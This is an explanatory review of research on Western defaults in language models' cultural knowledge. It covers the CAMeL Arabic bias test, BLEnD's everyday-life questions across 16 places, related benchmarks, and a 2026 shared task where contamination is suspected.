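# Western defaults in language models' cultural knowledge: Naous et al., BLEnD and the gaps for non-Western cultures

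## What it means for a model to default to the West

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in dozens of languages, but the names, dishes and customs in their answers come disproportionately from Europe and North America. This often happens even when the user writes in another language and describes another setting. The best-known example is in Arabic. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, a model built for Arabic, to complete Arabic sentences set in everyday Arab life. One sentence, as translated in the slides of their talk, begins "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink". Maghrib is the Muslim prayer at sunset. Between them, the models suggested wine, whisky and tequila, as well as hibiscus, coffee and mocha. Naous and colleagues point out that going for a drink in the Arab world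 usually means coffee or tea, and the mention of prayer should have ruled out alcohol anyway.

A language model is a predictor of text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, by having it guess what comes next and adjusting it until the guesses improve. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow; to write an answer, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats. The probability of a longer word is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If a model splits *whisky* in two, then for a sentence s:

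P(whisky | s) = P(whi | s) × P(sky | s, whi)

A researcher can put *whisky* and *coffee* into the same gap in a sentence and see which word the model assigns the higher probability. Naous and colleagues built their main score on this comparison. Here, saying that a model "prefers" whisky means only that it gives whisky the higher probability.

The numbers reflect the training text, which includes far more of some languages than others. Amharic and Hausa are low-resource languages, meaning there is little digital text in them to train on. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on how model outputs vary, notes that such languages and many dialects are systematically scarce in training collections. Arabic and Chinese have far more text, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain the whisky example.

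### Three failures that look alike

A Western default is a model's tendency to supply Western content or assume Western norms when the prompt names no culture or a non-Western one. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. The term covers at least three faults.

A model can default to the West in three ways. It may prefer Western content where anything would fit. For example, a user asks for a story about a neighbour's dinner, mentions no country, and gets roast chicken nearly every time. It may also ignore a cue, as when it suggests wine after Muslim prayer, though the sentence itself rules that answer out. And sometimes the model lacks the knowledge. In Egypt, according to one guide to etiquette, a polite guest leaves a little food on the plate. A model that didn't learn this in training will misjudge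 an Egyptian dinner, even if it gives the word "Egypt" a lot of weight.

Varying the prompt helps distinguish missing knowledge, knowledge the model fails to apply, and a preference for Western answers. If a model suggests whisky as a drink after prayer, a tester can ask it directly, in the same language, what observant Muslims in Cairo drink in the evening. If it now answers tea, it had the knowledge but failed to apply it; if it still answers whisky, it probably never had the knowledge. Testing for a preference requires many prompts without cultural cues, because one Western answer to an open question doesn't establish a preference. The faults can also reinforce each other. A model trained on almost no text about Hausa cooking may fall back on pasta, and on an open prompt that ignorance looks the same as a preference.

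### Holidays, neighbours and table manners

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving*, ran one of the early tests across languages. They asked models in English and ten other languages to "list 10" public holidays, songs, heroes, mountains and other items. They never named a country, reasoning that ordinary users don't either. They then used Wikipedia to count how many of the ten items belonged to the culture of the language. Items that several cultures share, such as New Year's Day, counted for all of them. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Its list of holidays in Chinese included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day, with Lunar New Year in ninth place. Its Arabic list included both Eids and Thanksgiving.

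Lack of knowledge explained little of this failure, since the lists improved a great deal when Wang and colleagues named the culture in the prompt. Training also mattered. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu trained on both Chinese and English, scored 7.6 in Chinese, while GPT-4 scored 1.8.

The study found a default to the English-speaking world, mainly the United States, so "Western" is the wrong word for what this test measures. ChatGPT scored 0.9 in German, the same as in Arabic, and 1.9 in French. Thanksgiving is as foreign in Germany as it is in Lebanon. Much later work on "Western bias" may be measuring the same default and giving it a broader name.

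In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied open-ended text in English only. They had GPT-4 and two smaller open models, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, continue sentences such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", after giving the neighbour one of 110 nationalities. They collected 100 continuations for each nationality on each of eight topics. An Algerian neighbour might get "traditional Algerian cuisine", or harira followed by a bracket explaining that it is a lentil soup. Such labels and explanations were much more common for some parts of the world than for others. On clothing, nearly all of GPT-4's continuations for African-Islamic and most Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. That figure is weaker than it sounds, since a continuation that merely repeated the word "Algerian" counted too. Explanatory brackets were rarest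 for English-speaking, Western European and East Asian countries. Li and colleagues read the brackets as a sign that the model treats its reader as an outsider to the culture, which seems right.

When the prompt no longer gave a nationality, what GPT-4 and Mistral wrote about a neighbour overlapped most with what they had written about Western European, English-speaking and Nordic neighbours. This shows the preference most directly, because the prompt contained no cultural cue for the models to ignore. Some of the overlap must be generic, however. Mistral associated swimming with 46 nationalities on every continent, so a neighbour who swims is not evidence of a Western default.

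Norms are harder to test than lists, because a model can go wrong on them in more ways. To address this, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) varied how much help the model got in *NormAd*. They took rules of etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, and had GPT-4 turn them into 2,633 very short stories without place names. In one, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the food. The model must say whether this is acceptable, answering yes, no or neutral, and it gets one of three hints: the country alone, the country plus a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or the rule itself. For Egypt, the rule is to leave some food, so the correct answer is no.

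Given only the country, the three best models answered 51% to 56% of the questions correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing among three answers. Adding the value raised their accuracy to between 59% and 63%. When given the rule, GPT-4 reached 87.6%, compared with 95.6% for people. So more than thirty points of GPT-4's shortfall came from not having the norm, or not retrieving it from the country name alone. Missing knowledge can't explain the remaining eight-point gap with people, because GPT-4 had been given the rule.

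These errors may not be about culture either. The leading models leaned towards answering "yes", and on stories where the rule was irrelevant they averaged only 42% even with the rule supplied, while people scored 98%. A model that agrees too readily will fail such a test in any country. It is harder to explain in this way why the stronger models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from African-Islamic ones. Rao and colleagues also report 91.6% for people given a country and a value, but that figure is based on 36 stories and on graduate students judging their own country, which is much easier than judging 75.

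### Chinese and English in 2026

All of those models are old by now. In January 2026, Tan and colleagues published a newer test, CEBiasBench, with 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese on food, festivals, etiquette, daily habits and traditions. The questions don't mention any culture, and people from different places would answer them differently. A second model labels each answer as Western, East Asian, African, Middle Eastern, other, or free of cultural tendency. Most earlier tests lacked that last option, so they had to count every answer as biased toward some culture.

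The choice of judge turns out to matter enormously. These are the labels that eight judges gave to the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5:

| Judge | Western, asked in English | Western, asked in Chinese | East Asian, asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 11% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 34% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 20% | 34% |
| Mistral Large | 87% | 46% | 35% |
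| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 40% | 42% |
| GLM4 9B | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45% | 17% | 37% |

Eight judges' estimates of how often GPT-5 defaults to the West in English ranged from 2% to 91%, but all eight found fewer Western answers in Chinese than in English. All but one also found many more East Asian answers in Chinese, up from 2% or less in English. The test was small and Tan and colleagues did not repeat their runs, but the drop in Western answers is more credible because judges who disagreed on almost everything else all found it. The results differ greatly from 2023, when ChatGPT listed Thanksgiving for Chinese readers, although the questions are too different for a strict comparison. They are also weak evidence about languages with less training text than Chinese.

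### What surveys of values measure

Other researchers give models questionnaires written for people, to see whose answers theirs resemble. This tests values rather than knowledge, since a model could know Chinese food well and still rate divorce the way an American would. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two such surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like American respondents than like Chinese ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, changed this only slightly. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, doubt that such questionnaires measure models' values reliably. In 49 of 117 pairings of a model with a question, the variation from random sampling and rewording exceeded the spread between models. A friendlier or more combative tone could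 move a model on a standard map of world values by up to 2.4 units, about as far as some countries lie from each other. Every model they could place still landed on the half of the map that they associate with Western bias, so their critique casts doubt on the exact position of any one model but not on the general lean towards the West.

### Bias by whose definition

If GPT-5 answers a Chinese-language question with Chinese customs, Wang and colleagues would have given it full marks, while Tan and colleagues count the answer as bias that has shifted from the West to East Asia. Both studies measure something real, but they measure different things. A reader could hardly guess the difference from the terms in their abstracts, "cultural dominance" in Wang et al. and "Western-centric bias" in Tan et al.

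Critics of the field have long complained, often with more reason about culture than about bias, that its papers rarely define their terms. In *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, Bhandari (2025) reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and found a concrete definition of bias in 75% of them. Only 45%, however, gave clear reasons why the behaviour was wrong, and 60% identified the people it directly affects vaguely or not at all. The papers without a definition included a follow-up to the Arabic study by two of its authors. One person chose and coded the 20 papers, so the figures are a rough guide at best. Dhingra notes that researchers seldom define culture and usually replace it with a stand-in such as a country, a language or a list of foods.

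The stand-in for culture matters most when a prompt names no culture, because the researcher then has to decide which answer is right. Wang and colleagues scored by language, which assumes that anyone who writes in Arabic wants Arab content. Naous and colleagues don't assume this. They write that a model should certainly adapt when the prompt is plainly Arab, but that the right default for a neutral prompt depends on who is asking, since an Arabic speaker living outside the Arab countries may prefer the culture of the place where they live. Similarly, someone who writes in English doesn't necessarily want Western content, because English is the everyday language of many people in Lagos and Mumbai.

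A model could offer answers from several cultures at once, which is roughly what Tan and colleagues reward, though they add that neutrality won't suit every task or user. Someone who wants one idea for dinner, for example, doesn't want suggestions from several cultures. A model could also infer the user's culture, but Rao and colleagues warn that too much of this can come across as mimicry or even manipulation. They would have models follow preferences that users state and let users turn the adaptation off. When a user states no preference, no single answer is correct, so one Western reply to a neutral prompt is weak evidence of a fault. The evidence is stronger when the same lean appears across hundreds of prompts, and strongest when the reply contradicts a cue in the prompt, like the sunset prayer.

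## The test by Naous et al. of Arab and Western names, food and places

A single example of a model suggesting whisky after prayer proves little, so Naous and colleagues built a test with thousands of cases. Their dataset, CAMeL, contains 20,368 entities and 628 Arabic sentences with a gap where an entity should go. The entities are named things that people associate with a culture, such as Fatima, lasagna or Liverpool football club.

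### Building the lists and the sentences

The entities are of eight types: personal names, food, drinks, clothing, cities, authors, places of worship and football clubs. Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, had plenty of cities, authors and clubs with Arabic labels, but it covered daily life much less well. For example, it had two Arab drinks and 49 Western ones. To fill such gaps, the team searched a large collection of Arabic web pages for phrases that tend to come just before an entity, such as "sister named", and took the next word or two. This produced 5,000 to 10,000 candidates per type, and the team discarded most of them.

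Two native Arabic-speaking students labeled the candidates as Arab, Western (European or North American), other foreign, not specific to any culture, or not an entity. Only the Arab and Western ones went into CAMeL. The students' agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

However, the lists are uneven. They contain 12,497 cities, of which 11,436 are Western, but only 54 Arab drinks. Some labels are also rather crude. Mosques count as Arab and churches as Western, although Egypt and Lebanon have large Christian communities. Arab clothing means traditional dress such as the jellabiya, while Western clothing includes the hoodie, which many people in Cairo wear.

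The sentences come from real tweets. For the 250 grounded prompts, the researchers searched for Arab entities and for phrases such as "the Arab city", kept tweets in which only an Arab entity would make sense, and removed the entity. In one, the writer recalls a moving recitation of the Quran during Ramadan prayers, and the mosque's name is missing. The other 378 prompts are neutral, so either an Arab or a Western entity fits. In one, the writer begins "I ate" and calls the missing dish the worst thing anyone could eat. About two thirds of the grounded prompts are in dialect, which makes them closer to how people write than most test material is.

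### The Cultural Bias Score

The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) is the percentage of Western-Arab pairs in which the model finds the Western entity more probable. For a prompt t, with Arab entities a₁ to a_N and Western entities b₁ to b_M of the same type:

CBS(t) = 100% × 1/(N × M) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[P(bⱼ | t) > P(aᵢ | t)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so the double sum counts the pairs in which the model gives the Western entity the higher probability. Naous and colleagues then averaged the scores over all prompts of a type and over the types.

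For example, a prompt might be about an Arab drink that calms the nerves late at night. A model might give jallab, a drink made with date or grape syrup, a probability of 4%, and karak, a spiced milky tea, 1%. These numbers and those for the three Western drinks in the table are invented. Each cell gives the winner of one comparison.

| | Jallab (4%) | Karak (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gin (3%) | Jallab | Gin |
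| Scotch (2%) | Jallab | Scotch |
| Irish cream (0.5%) | Jallab | Karak |

Western drinks rank higher in two of the six comparisons, so the CBS is 33%. It would be 0% if every Arab drink ranked above every Western one, 50% if Western drinks ranked higher in half the pairs, and 100% if they ranked higher in all of them. On a grounded prompt, where only Arab entities fit, a good model should have a CBS close to 0%. On a neutral prompt, 50% means no preference, provided that the two lists are equally well known.

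The score depends on the model's whole ranking, including answers a user would be unlikely to see. The model in the example would most likely suggest jallab, a good answer, but it scores 33% because it ranks karak low. If the probability of gin rose to 5%, gin would become the most likely answer, but the score would rise only to 50%. A model could also write only Arab dishes and still get a middling CBS because it has never learned the obscure ones.

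Words that a model splits into pieces cause a subtler problem. Naous and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the pieces instead of multiplying them. If a model gives *whi* a probability of 1% and then gives *sky* 90% after *whi*, the product is 0.9% but the average is 45.5%. *Coffee*, as a single piece with 5%, is much likelier than *whisky* but scores lower under averaging. A geometric average, 9.5%, also wrongly ranks *whisky* higher. Averaging keeps long words from scoring lower just because they are long, but it favours words whose endings are easy to guess. Whether that helps Arab or Western entities depends on how each model splits them.

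### Near 50% with the cue and without it

Naous and colleagues scored 22 versions of language models, all from 2024 or earlier. They drew 50 entities at random from each list, or 2,500 pairs per prompt where the lists were long enough, and repeated the draw five times. They couldn't score GPT-4, one of the two models in the whisky example, because OpenAI didn't make its probabilities for arbitrary text available. These are the results for eight of the models:

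| Model | Languages | Grounded, average | Neutral, average | Food, grounded | Places of worship, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBERT | Arabic | 46.4% | 48.2% | 38% | 65% |
| AraGPT2 large | Arabic | 45.5% | 46.1% | 50% | 63% |
| CAMeLBERT | Arabic | 57.1% | 60.3% | 49% | 53% |
| mBERT | many | 49.2% | 49.8% | 48% | 80% |
| XLM-R large | many | 54.0% | 55.8% | 46% | 84% |
| mT5-XXL | many | 48.8% | 46.3% | 51% | 50% |
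| BLOOM | many | 63.5% | 61.7% | 59% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | many | 62.5% | 60.9% | 64% | 62% |

Of the 22 models, AraGPT2 large has the lowest average on grounded prompts and BLOOM has the highest. Naous and colleagues conclude that the models prefer Western entities even in Arab contexts, and their slides give the rate as "45-60% of the time". *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) and *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) both repeat this claim, describing it as a systematic preference or bias.

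A score below 50% means that a model preferred the Arab entity more often than the Western one. On grounded prompts, eight of the 22 models averaged below 50%, and 15 averaged between 45% and 55%. On food, 16 of the 22 favoured the Arab dish more often than not. BLOOM and GPT-3.5 showed the clearest preference for Western entities. BLOOM scored above 57% on every type of entity, and GPT-3.5 scored above 60% on every type except authors, where it scored 44%. For most of the other models, it is too strong to say that they prefer Western entities.

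The tables give much stronger evidence that the models failed to use the cue. If they had used it, their scores should have dropped from around 50% on neutral prompts to nearly 0% on grounded ones. The average drop across the 22 models was about one percentage point. No model's average changed by more than 3.3 points, and five models, including BLOOM and GPT-3.5, averaged higher on the prompts with an Arab cue.

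This comparison is also more reliable than the scores. Nobody matched the sampled entities for fame, so a score of 60% could mean that a model favours the West, or just that the Western list contains more familiar words. But both kinds of prompt used the same lists, so an imbalance in fame can't explain why the cue made so little difference.

The comparison is imperfect because the grounded and neutral prompts are different tweets. A cleaner design would use the same sentence with and without its Arab reference. On drinks, the score of MARBERT, a model trained on Arabic tweets, rose from 38% on neutral prompts to 51% on grounded ones, and the word "Arab" is unlikely to have made the model favour Western drinks more. Differences in wording could easily cause such changes for one type of entity, but they are unlikely to have hidden a large effect of the cue in all 22 models. Averaging over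 word pieces probably doesn't explain the small effect either. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025), a version of the test for Asian languages, multiplied the probabilities and again found grounded and neutral scores close together.

Scores also varied widely between types, which the averages don't show. XLM-R large scored 39% on women's names and 84% on places of worship, so after a sentence about hearing the Quran it usually assigned a higher probability to a church than to a mosque. On neutral prompts it scored 88%, which suggests that something about the two lists already favoured churches and that the cue had little effect. For men's clothing, 18 of the 22 models favoured Western items. Frequency may explain this, since people probably write about hoodies more often than about traditional robes.

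### Are multilingual models worse?

Naous and colleagues also report that models trained on many languages have a stronger Western bias than those trained only on Arabic. The averages on grounded prompts support this, at 54.8% against 50.8%, but several models are clear exceptions. mBERT and mT5-XXL, which each cover about a hundred languages, scored below 50%. The three versions of CAMeLBERT, trained only on Arabic, scored about 57%, higher than seven of the eleven multilingual models.

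Much of the difference comes from BLOOM, GPT-3.5 and AceGPT, an Arabic adaptation of Meta's Llama 2. Without them, the multilingual average falls to 52%. All three are GPT-type models, which read only the text before the blank, whereas models such as mBERT and ARBERT read the whole sentence. The researchers reworded some prompts to put the Arab reference before the blank. BLOOM and GPT-3.5 are also hundreds of times larger than most of the Arabic-only models. AceGPT has only 54 Arabic pieces in its vocabulary, so it has to spell out Arabic words almost letter by letter, and averaging over the pieces makes its 60% especially hard to interpret. Given these differences between the models, the number of languages may explain little of the difference in scores.

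To find a possible explanation for the bias, Naous and colleagues looked at how the models represent entities internally, as long lists of numbers. In most Arabic-only models, the Arab and Western entities formed separate clusters, while in several multilingual ones they were mixed together. The researchers measured this separation with the Davies-Bouldin index, which is lower when clusters are tight and far apart. The two versions of XLM-R stood out with high scores of about 7, but mBERT, at 4.1, separated the groups better than the large version of the Arabic-only AraBERT did, at 4.4. The separation also doesn't predict the bias scores well. XLM-R base, for example, had the worst separation of all and a CBS of 50%.

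Most of the Arabic-only models scored close to 50% on grounded prompts, so training on a single language doesn't teach a model to respond to that language's cultural cues. Naous and colleagues suspect that the Arabic text in the models' training data often deals with Western topics.

### Two attempts to fix it with the prompt

The researchers tried two simple remedies. One, putting the label "[Arab]" in front of the prompt, had little effect. This is not very surprising, because many of the grounded prompts already contain the word "Arab", and if that word doesn't change a model's output, repeating it may well not change it either.

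The other was to put one or five randomly chosen Arab entities before the prompt, never including the one under test. This lowered the CBS of most models, which suggests that they had some knowledge of which entities belong together and that lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation for their scores. However, the models may have just continued a pattern. After five Arab dishes, a sixth is likely even if the grandmother who is cooking has no effect on the model's prediction. The remedy is also awkward in practice, since a user who wants ideas for an Arab dinner would first have to list some Arab dishes.

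### Poor Khaldoon and handsome Charles

CBS can't measure how a model portrays people, so Naous and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, in Arabic, to write a story about a character with each of the 1,533 personal names in CAMeL. For each adjective in the stories, they calculated its odds among all adjectives in the stories with Western names and divided them by its odds in the stories with Arab names. An odds ratio of 1 means the adjective was equally common in both groups. If "poor" made up 10 of every 1,000 adjectives in the Western stories and 30 of every 1,000 in the Arab ones, its odds ratio would be about a third.

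The models more often described Arab men as "poor", "modest" and "traditional", and Western men as "wealthy", "popular" and "romantic". The differences were large, with ratios from 0.16 to 7.44 for the selected adjectives. GPT-4 wrote that a character called Al-Aas grew up in a poor and modest family for whom life was "a daily battle for survival", while Emerson was popular in his town for his sharp mind. The models also described Arab women as poor and traditional, and often as generous, but they didn't describe Western women as wealthy the way they did Western men.

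This is the most troubling of the results, because it concerns text that a user would read. It is also less systematic than it looks from the numbers. The researchers went through the 50 adjectives at each extreme and picked out those that matched a published scheme of stereotypes, which was bound to turn up some. The names may also have contributed, since Al-Aas and Abu Al-Fadl, another character born into poverty, are old-fashioned names that could lead a model to set its story in the past. Comparing modern names from both cultures would be fairer. Still, when the researchers read the stories, they repeatedly found Arab characters "born into a poor and modest family", and much less often Western ones.

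### Recognising names and judging moods

The last two tests concern routine language processing. In named entity recognition, a model has to mark the names of people and places in a text. Naous and colleagues filled the grounded prompts with Arab or Western entities and compared the models' F1 scores. F1 combines precision P, the share of the marked items that are correct, with recall R, the share of the real items that the model marked:

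F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a text mentions 100 places and a model marks 80 items, 60 of them correctly, precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. Most models did better on Western entities, by around 5 points for personal names and up to 20 points for locations. The evidence is stronger because the sentences were about Arab settings. Even in a sentence about an Arab city, the models found Atlanta more easily than names like Beirut. The reason may not be a preference for the West, since many Arab place names are also ordinary Arabic words, which makes them harder to spot, as Naous and Xu found in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025).

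In the sentiment test, the models classified each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Again only the entity changed, so a complaint about kabsa, an Arab rice dish, should get the same label as a complaint about lasagna. Nearly all models made more false negatives on the sentences with Arab entities, which Naous and colleagues take as a sign that the models wrongly associate these entities with negative feelings. False positives showed no clear pattern. The effect was small, with differences of at most about 400 sentences in sets of around 12,000, and the models' F1 scores hardly differed between the two cultures. The models had also learned the task from hotel reviews, which are very different in subject and style from the tweets used in the test.

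## BLEnD and everyday life in 16 countries and regions

A CAMeL score can't distinguish a preference for gin from a lack of knowledge about karak, but direct questions about local habits can test knowledge. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) compiled 500 such questions on food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, and collected answers from 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. They reasoned that people seldom write down, on Wikipedia or elsewhere, what they keep in the backyard or feed to small children.

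### From a question about snacks to a score

One of BLEnD's 500 questions is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions per topic, with instructions to avoid stereotypes, yes-or-no questions and plain facts. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that fitted only one country, and replaced "your country" with the name of each place. Native speakers then translated the questions, so the snack question appears in Amharic for Ethiopia and in Korean for North Korea. Every question also exists in English, for a total of 15,000.

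Five local people answered each question, giving up to three answers each. They had to be native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the country or region, although three of the five North Koreans had not lived there that long. One or two of the locals then removed nonsensical answers, merged variants of the same answer, translated everything into English and counted the votes. On a question about street food, all five Mexicans named tacos and three named quesadillas. In Ethiopia, chips got four votes and qollo, a roasted-grain snack, got two.

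To score a model, the software reduces words to their basic forms and checks whether the model's answer contains any answer that a local person gave:

s(q) = 1 if the answer to question q contains an accepted answer, and 0 if not

S = 100% × 1/|Q| × Σ s(q)

Here Q is the set of questions about one place, excluding any that three or more of the local people couldn't answer. Myung and colleagues averaged the scores from two prompts, one plain and one that told the model to answer as a person from that place.

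A model gets the same credit for naming a snack that one person gave as for naming one that all five gave, so the test is easier where people's answers vary. Americans gave 4.4 different answers per question on average and Ethiopians 2.6, so a guess about the United States is more likely to be accepted. But this can't explain much of the gap between countries. Models did badly on Assam, a state in north-east India, even though it had the most accepted answers. GPT-4 scored 81% on South Korea, with only 2.8 accepted answers per question.

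BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version, in English only. The right option is the answer with the most votes in the country, and the wrong ones are popular answers from other countries. The researchers used GPT-4 to remove wrong options that meant the same as an answer locals had given, and to invent options where too few were left. They then combined the wrong options in every possible way, which turned fewer than 500 questions into 37,557. As a result, topics are unevenly represented. For example, 2,135 of the 3,699 questions about Iran concern holidays.

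Multiple-choice questions require much less knowledge than short-answer questions. A model that has to pick a Mexican street food from tacos, pita gyros, doner kebabs and Korean rice cakes only needs to associate tacos with Mexico. On questions about Ethiopia, GPT-4 scored 67% with multiple choice and 46% with short answers in English.

### The language of the question

In 2024, the models' average short-answer score in the local language was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. GPT-4 did best overall, but its scores ranged from 83% for the United States to 26% for Ethiopia.

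That gap reflects both language and culture, since the American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic. When the questions about Ethiopia were in English, GPT-4 scored 46%, so about 20 of the 57 points come from the language. Scores also differ between cultures that share a language. In Korean, GPT-4 scored 81% on questions about South Korea and 49% on those about North Korea, and a shortage of Korean text can't explain that difference.

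Myung and colleagues concluded that models do better in the local language where it has plenty of text, and better in English where it doesn't. This was true of the average model, but less so of the two strongest, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus:

| Place and language | GPT-4, local | GPT-4, English | Claude 3 Opus, local | Claude 3 Opus, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Spanish | 79% | 68% | 79% | 61% |
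| China, Chinese | 77% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| Iran, Persian | 73% | 65% | 78% | 61% |
| Azerbaijan, Azerbaijani | 62% | 65% | 70% | 61% |
| Assam, Assamese | 49% | 54% | 52% | 49% |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | 46% | 38% | 46% | 35% |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 26% | 46% | 35% | 41% |

Claude 3 Opus did better in the local language everywhere except Ethiopia. The advantage of English over low-resource languages may therefore have come more from how poorly most models of the time wrote those languages than from which language they had learned the facts in. Scoring could also explain some of the advantage of local languages, because a dish can have one name in Hausa and several possible English translations, not all of which are on the list of accepted answers.

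If a model knows something in Spanish that it can't produce in English, it should be possible to train it to give that answer in English too. Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Consensus*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They had the model answer thousands of cultural questions several times in English and in a local language. They assumed the model knew more in the language where its answers were more consistent, translated its most typical answer from that language into the other, and trained the model on the result. They used no outside source of correct answers. On BLEnD, the model's average score in English rose from 53.6% to 58.9%.

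This is decent evidence for hidden knowledge, but hidden knowledge can't account for all of the gain. Scores also rose on questions about the United States. On questions about Ethiopia, the model gained four points in English even though it had scored only 4% in Amharic and so had little to transfer. When Soegeng and colleagues picked the training answers at random instead of by consistency, English scores still rose by about two points. The remaining three points of the gain are better evidence that knowledge moved between languages. The average score in local languages hardly changed, and scores in Hausa, Assamese and Amharic fell by about three points.

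### What GPT-4 said when it was wrong

A low score on Ethiopia doesn't show that a model answered with American habits. To find out what went wrong, Myung and colleagues had local people review 120 GPT-4 answers per place that the software had marked as wrong. All were in the local language. These are the counts for eight of the places; one answer could have more than one fault:

| Place | Another country's view | Stereotype | Nonsense | Refusal |
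|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 5 | 58 | 29 | 10 |
| West Java | 2 | 26 | 46 | 4 |
| Assam | 2 | 23 | 25 | 8 |
| Azerbaijan | 16 | 16 | 13 | 21 |
| North Korea | 15 | 15 | 8 | 20 |
| Northern Nigeria | 9 | 3 | 22 | 1 |
| Spain | 14 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| United States | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Only a small minority of answers about any country took another country's point of view, and the other country was often a neighbour. For North Korea it was mostly South Korea, and for Azerbaijan it was often another country in the Caucasus. When asked about Algeria, GPT-4 called okra by its Middle Eastern name. A few answers were Western, such as pumpkin pie for Halloween in Greece, where few people celebrate the holiday, but these can't account for much of the gap.

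The Ethiopian errors, by contrast, contain too much of the local culture, or at least of the little that outsiders associate with it. GPT-4 answered most questions about food with injera, the national flatbread, whether it fitted or not. It made similar errors elsewhere, inventing a sports tournament in Assam named after Bihu, the main local festival, and naming Kim Jong Un as the most popular fruit in North Korea. These answers resemble the "traditional" clothing that Li and colleagues found in GPT-4's descriptions of African and Asian neighbours. GPT-4 probably lacked the knowledge and fell back on the best-known thing about each place.

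Models could still default to Western answers in other settings. BLEnD can't show what a model would suggest without a cue, because every question names the place and one of the two prompts also tells the model to answer as a local. The multiple-choice version could be used to test directly for a Western lean, because most of its wrong options come from a known country. Researchers could count how often models wrongly pick the American or British answer and compare that with how often it is offered. Neither Myung and colleagues nor the organisers of the later competition report such a count.

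The review also found that many of the rejected answers were acceptable. The reviewers accepted 67% of those about the United States and 28% of those about Ethiopia, counting answers that fit only some people or situations as half right. If those rates hold for all of GPT-4's rejected answers, its true scores would be about 94% and 47%. The gap would still be very large, at 48 points instead of 57.

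### Near-perfect scores in 2026

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), a competition for research teams, extended BLEnD to 33 combinations of language and place, adding Egypt, Ireland, Japan and others. The rules barred teams from training on the questions. On the original multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt scored 95% for the United States and 77% for Ethiopia. The best system, from the team GUIR, scored 98.5% overall and 96.5% for Ethiopia.

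GUIR's system had GPT-5-mini reason through each question, used a majority vote across places to correct inconsistent answers, and had three copies of a model debate what remained. Voting may help because the original test repeats the same question about a country with different wrong options. The right answer recurs, so a system can correct its mistakes by comparing its own answers, which has little to do with culture.

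The new questions are a better test because the old ones had been public since 2024. GUIR scored 94.8% on the new questions, and GPT-4.1 scored 92.7%. The new questions weren't harder for GPT-4.1, which had scored 87.9% on the old ones, yet GUIR's lead shrank from almost 11 points to two. Most of GUIR's advantage therefore depended on something particular to the old questions.

The short-answer scores are even more suspicious. On the old questions, the winning team, king001, scored 98% in Amharic and 100% in Chinese. On the new ones it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Knowledge alone is unlikely to produce a perfect score on a test that rejects so many good answers. When GUIR had people check its Persian answers, their ratings were 18 points higher than the software's.

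Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini were trained on the published answers. King001's system used GPT-5.2, but it also used retrieval, searching a collection of documents and putting the most relevant passages into the prompt. If the published answers were in that collection, the system could have looked them up. This would also explain why its scores in English and in the local language were identical in ten of 14 places and less than a point apart in the rest. By contrast, GPT-4.1 scored 35% on Ethiopia in Amharic and 42% in English.

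Other teams' results suggest that retrieval helps only somewhat. The CultRAG team found that retrieval improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes worsened those about Britain and the United States. In *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model five passages per question, favouring passages that mentioned the region. The model still did much worse on Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and West Java than on better-documented places. They don't report the model's score without the passages, so it's unclear how much retrieval helped.

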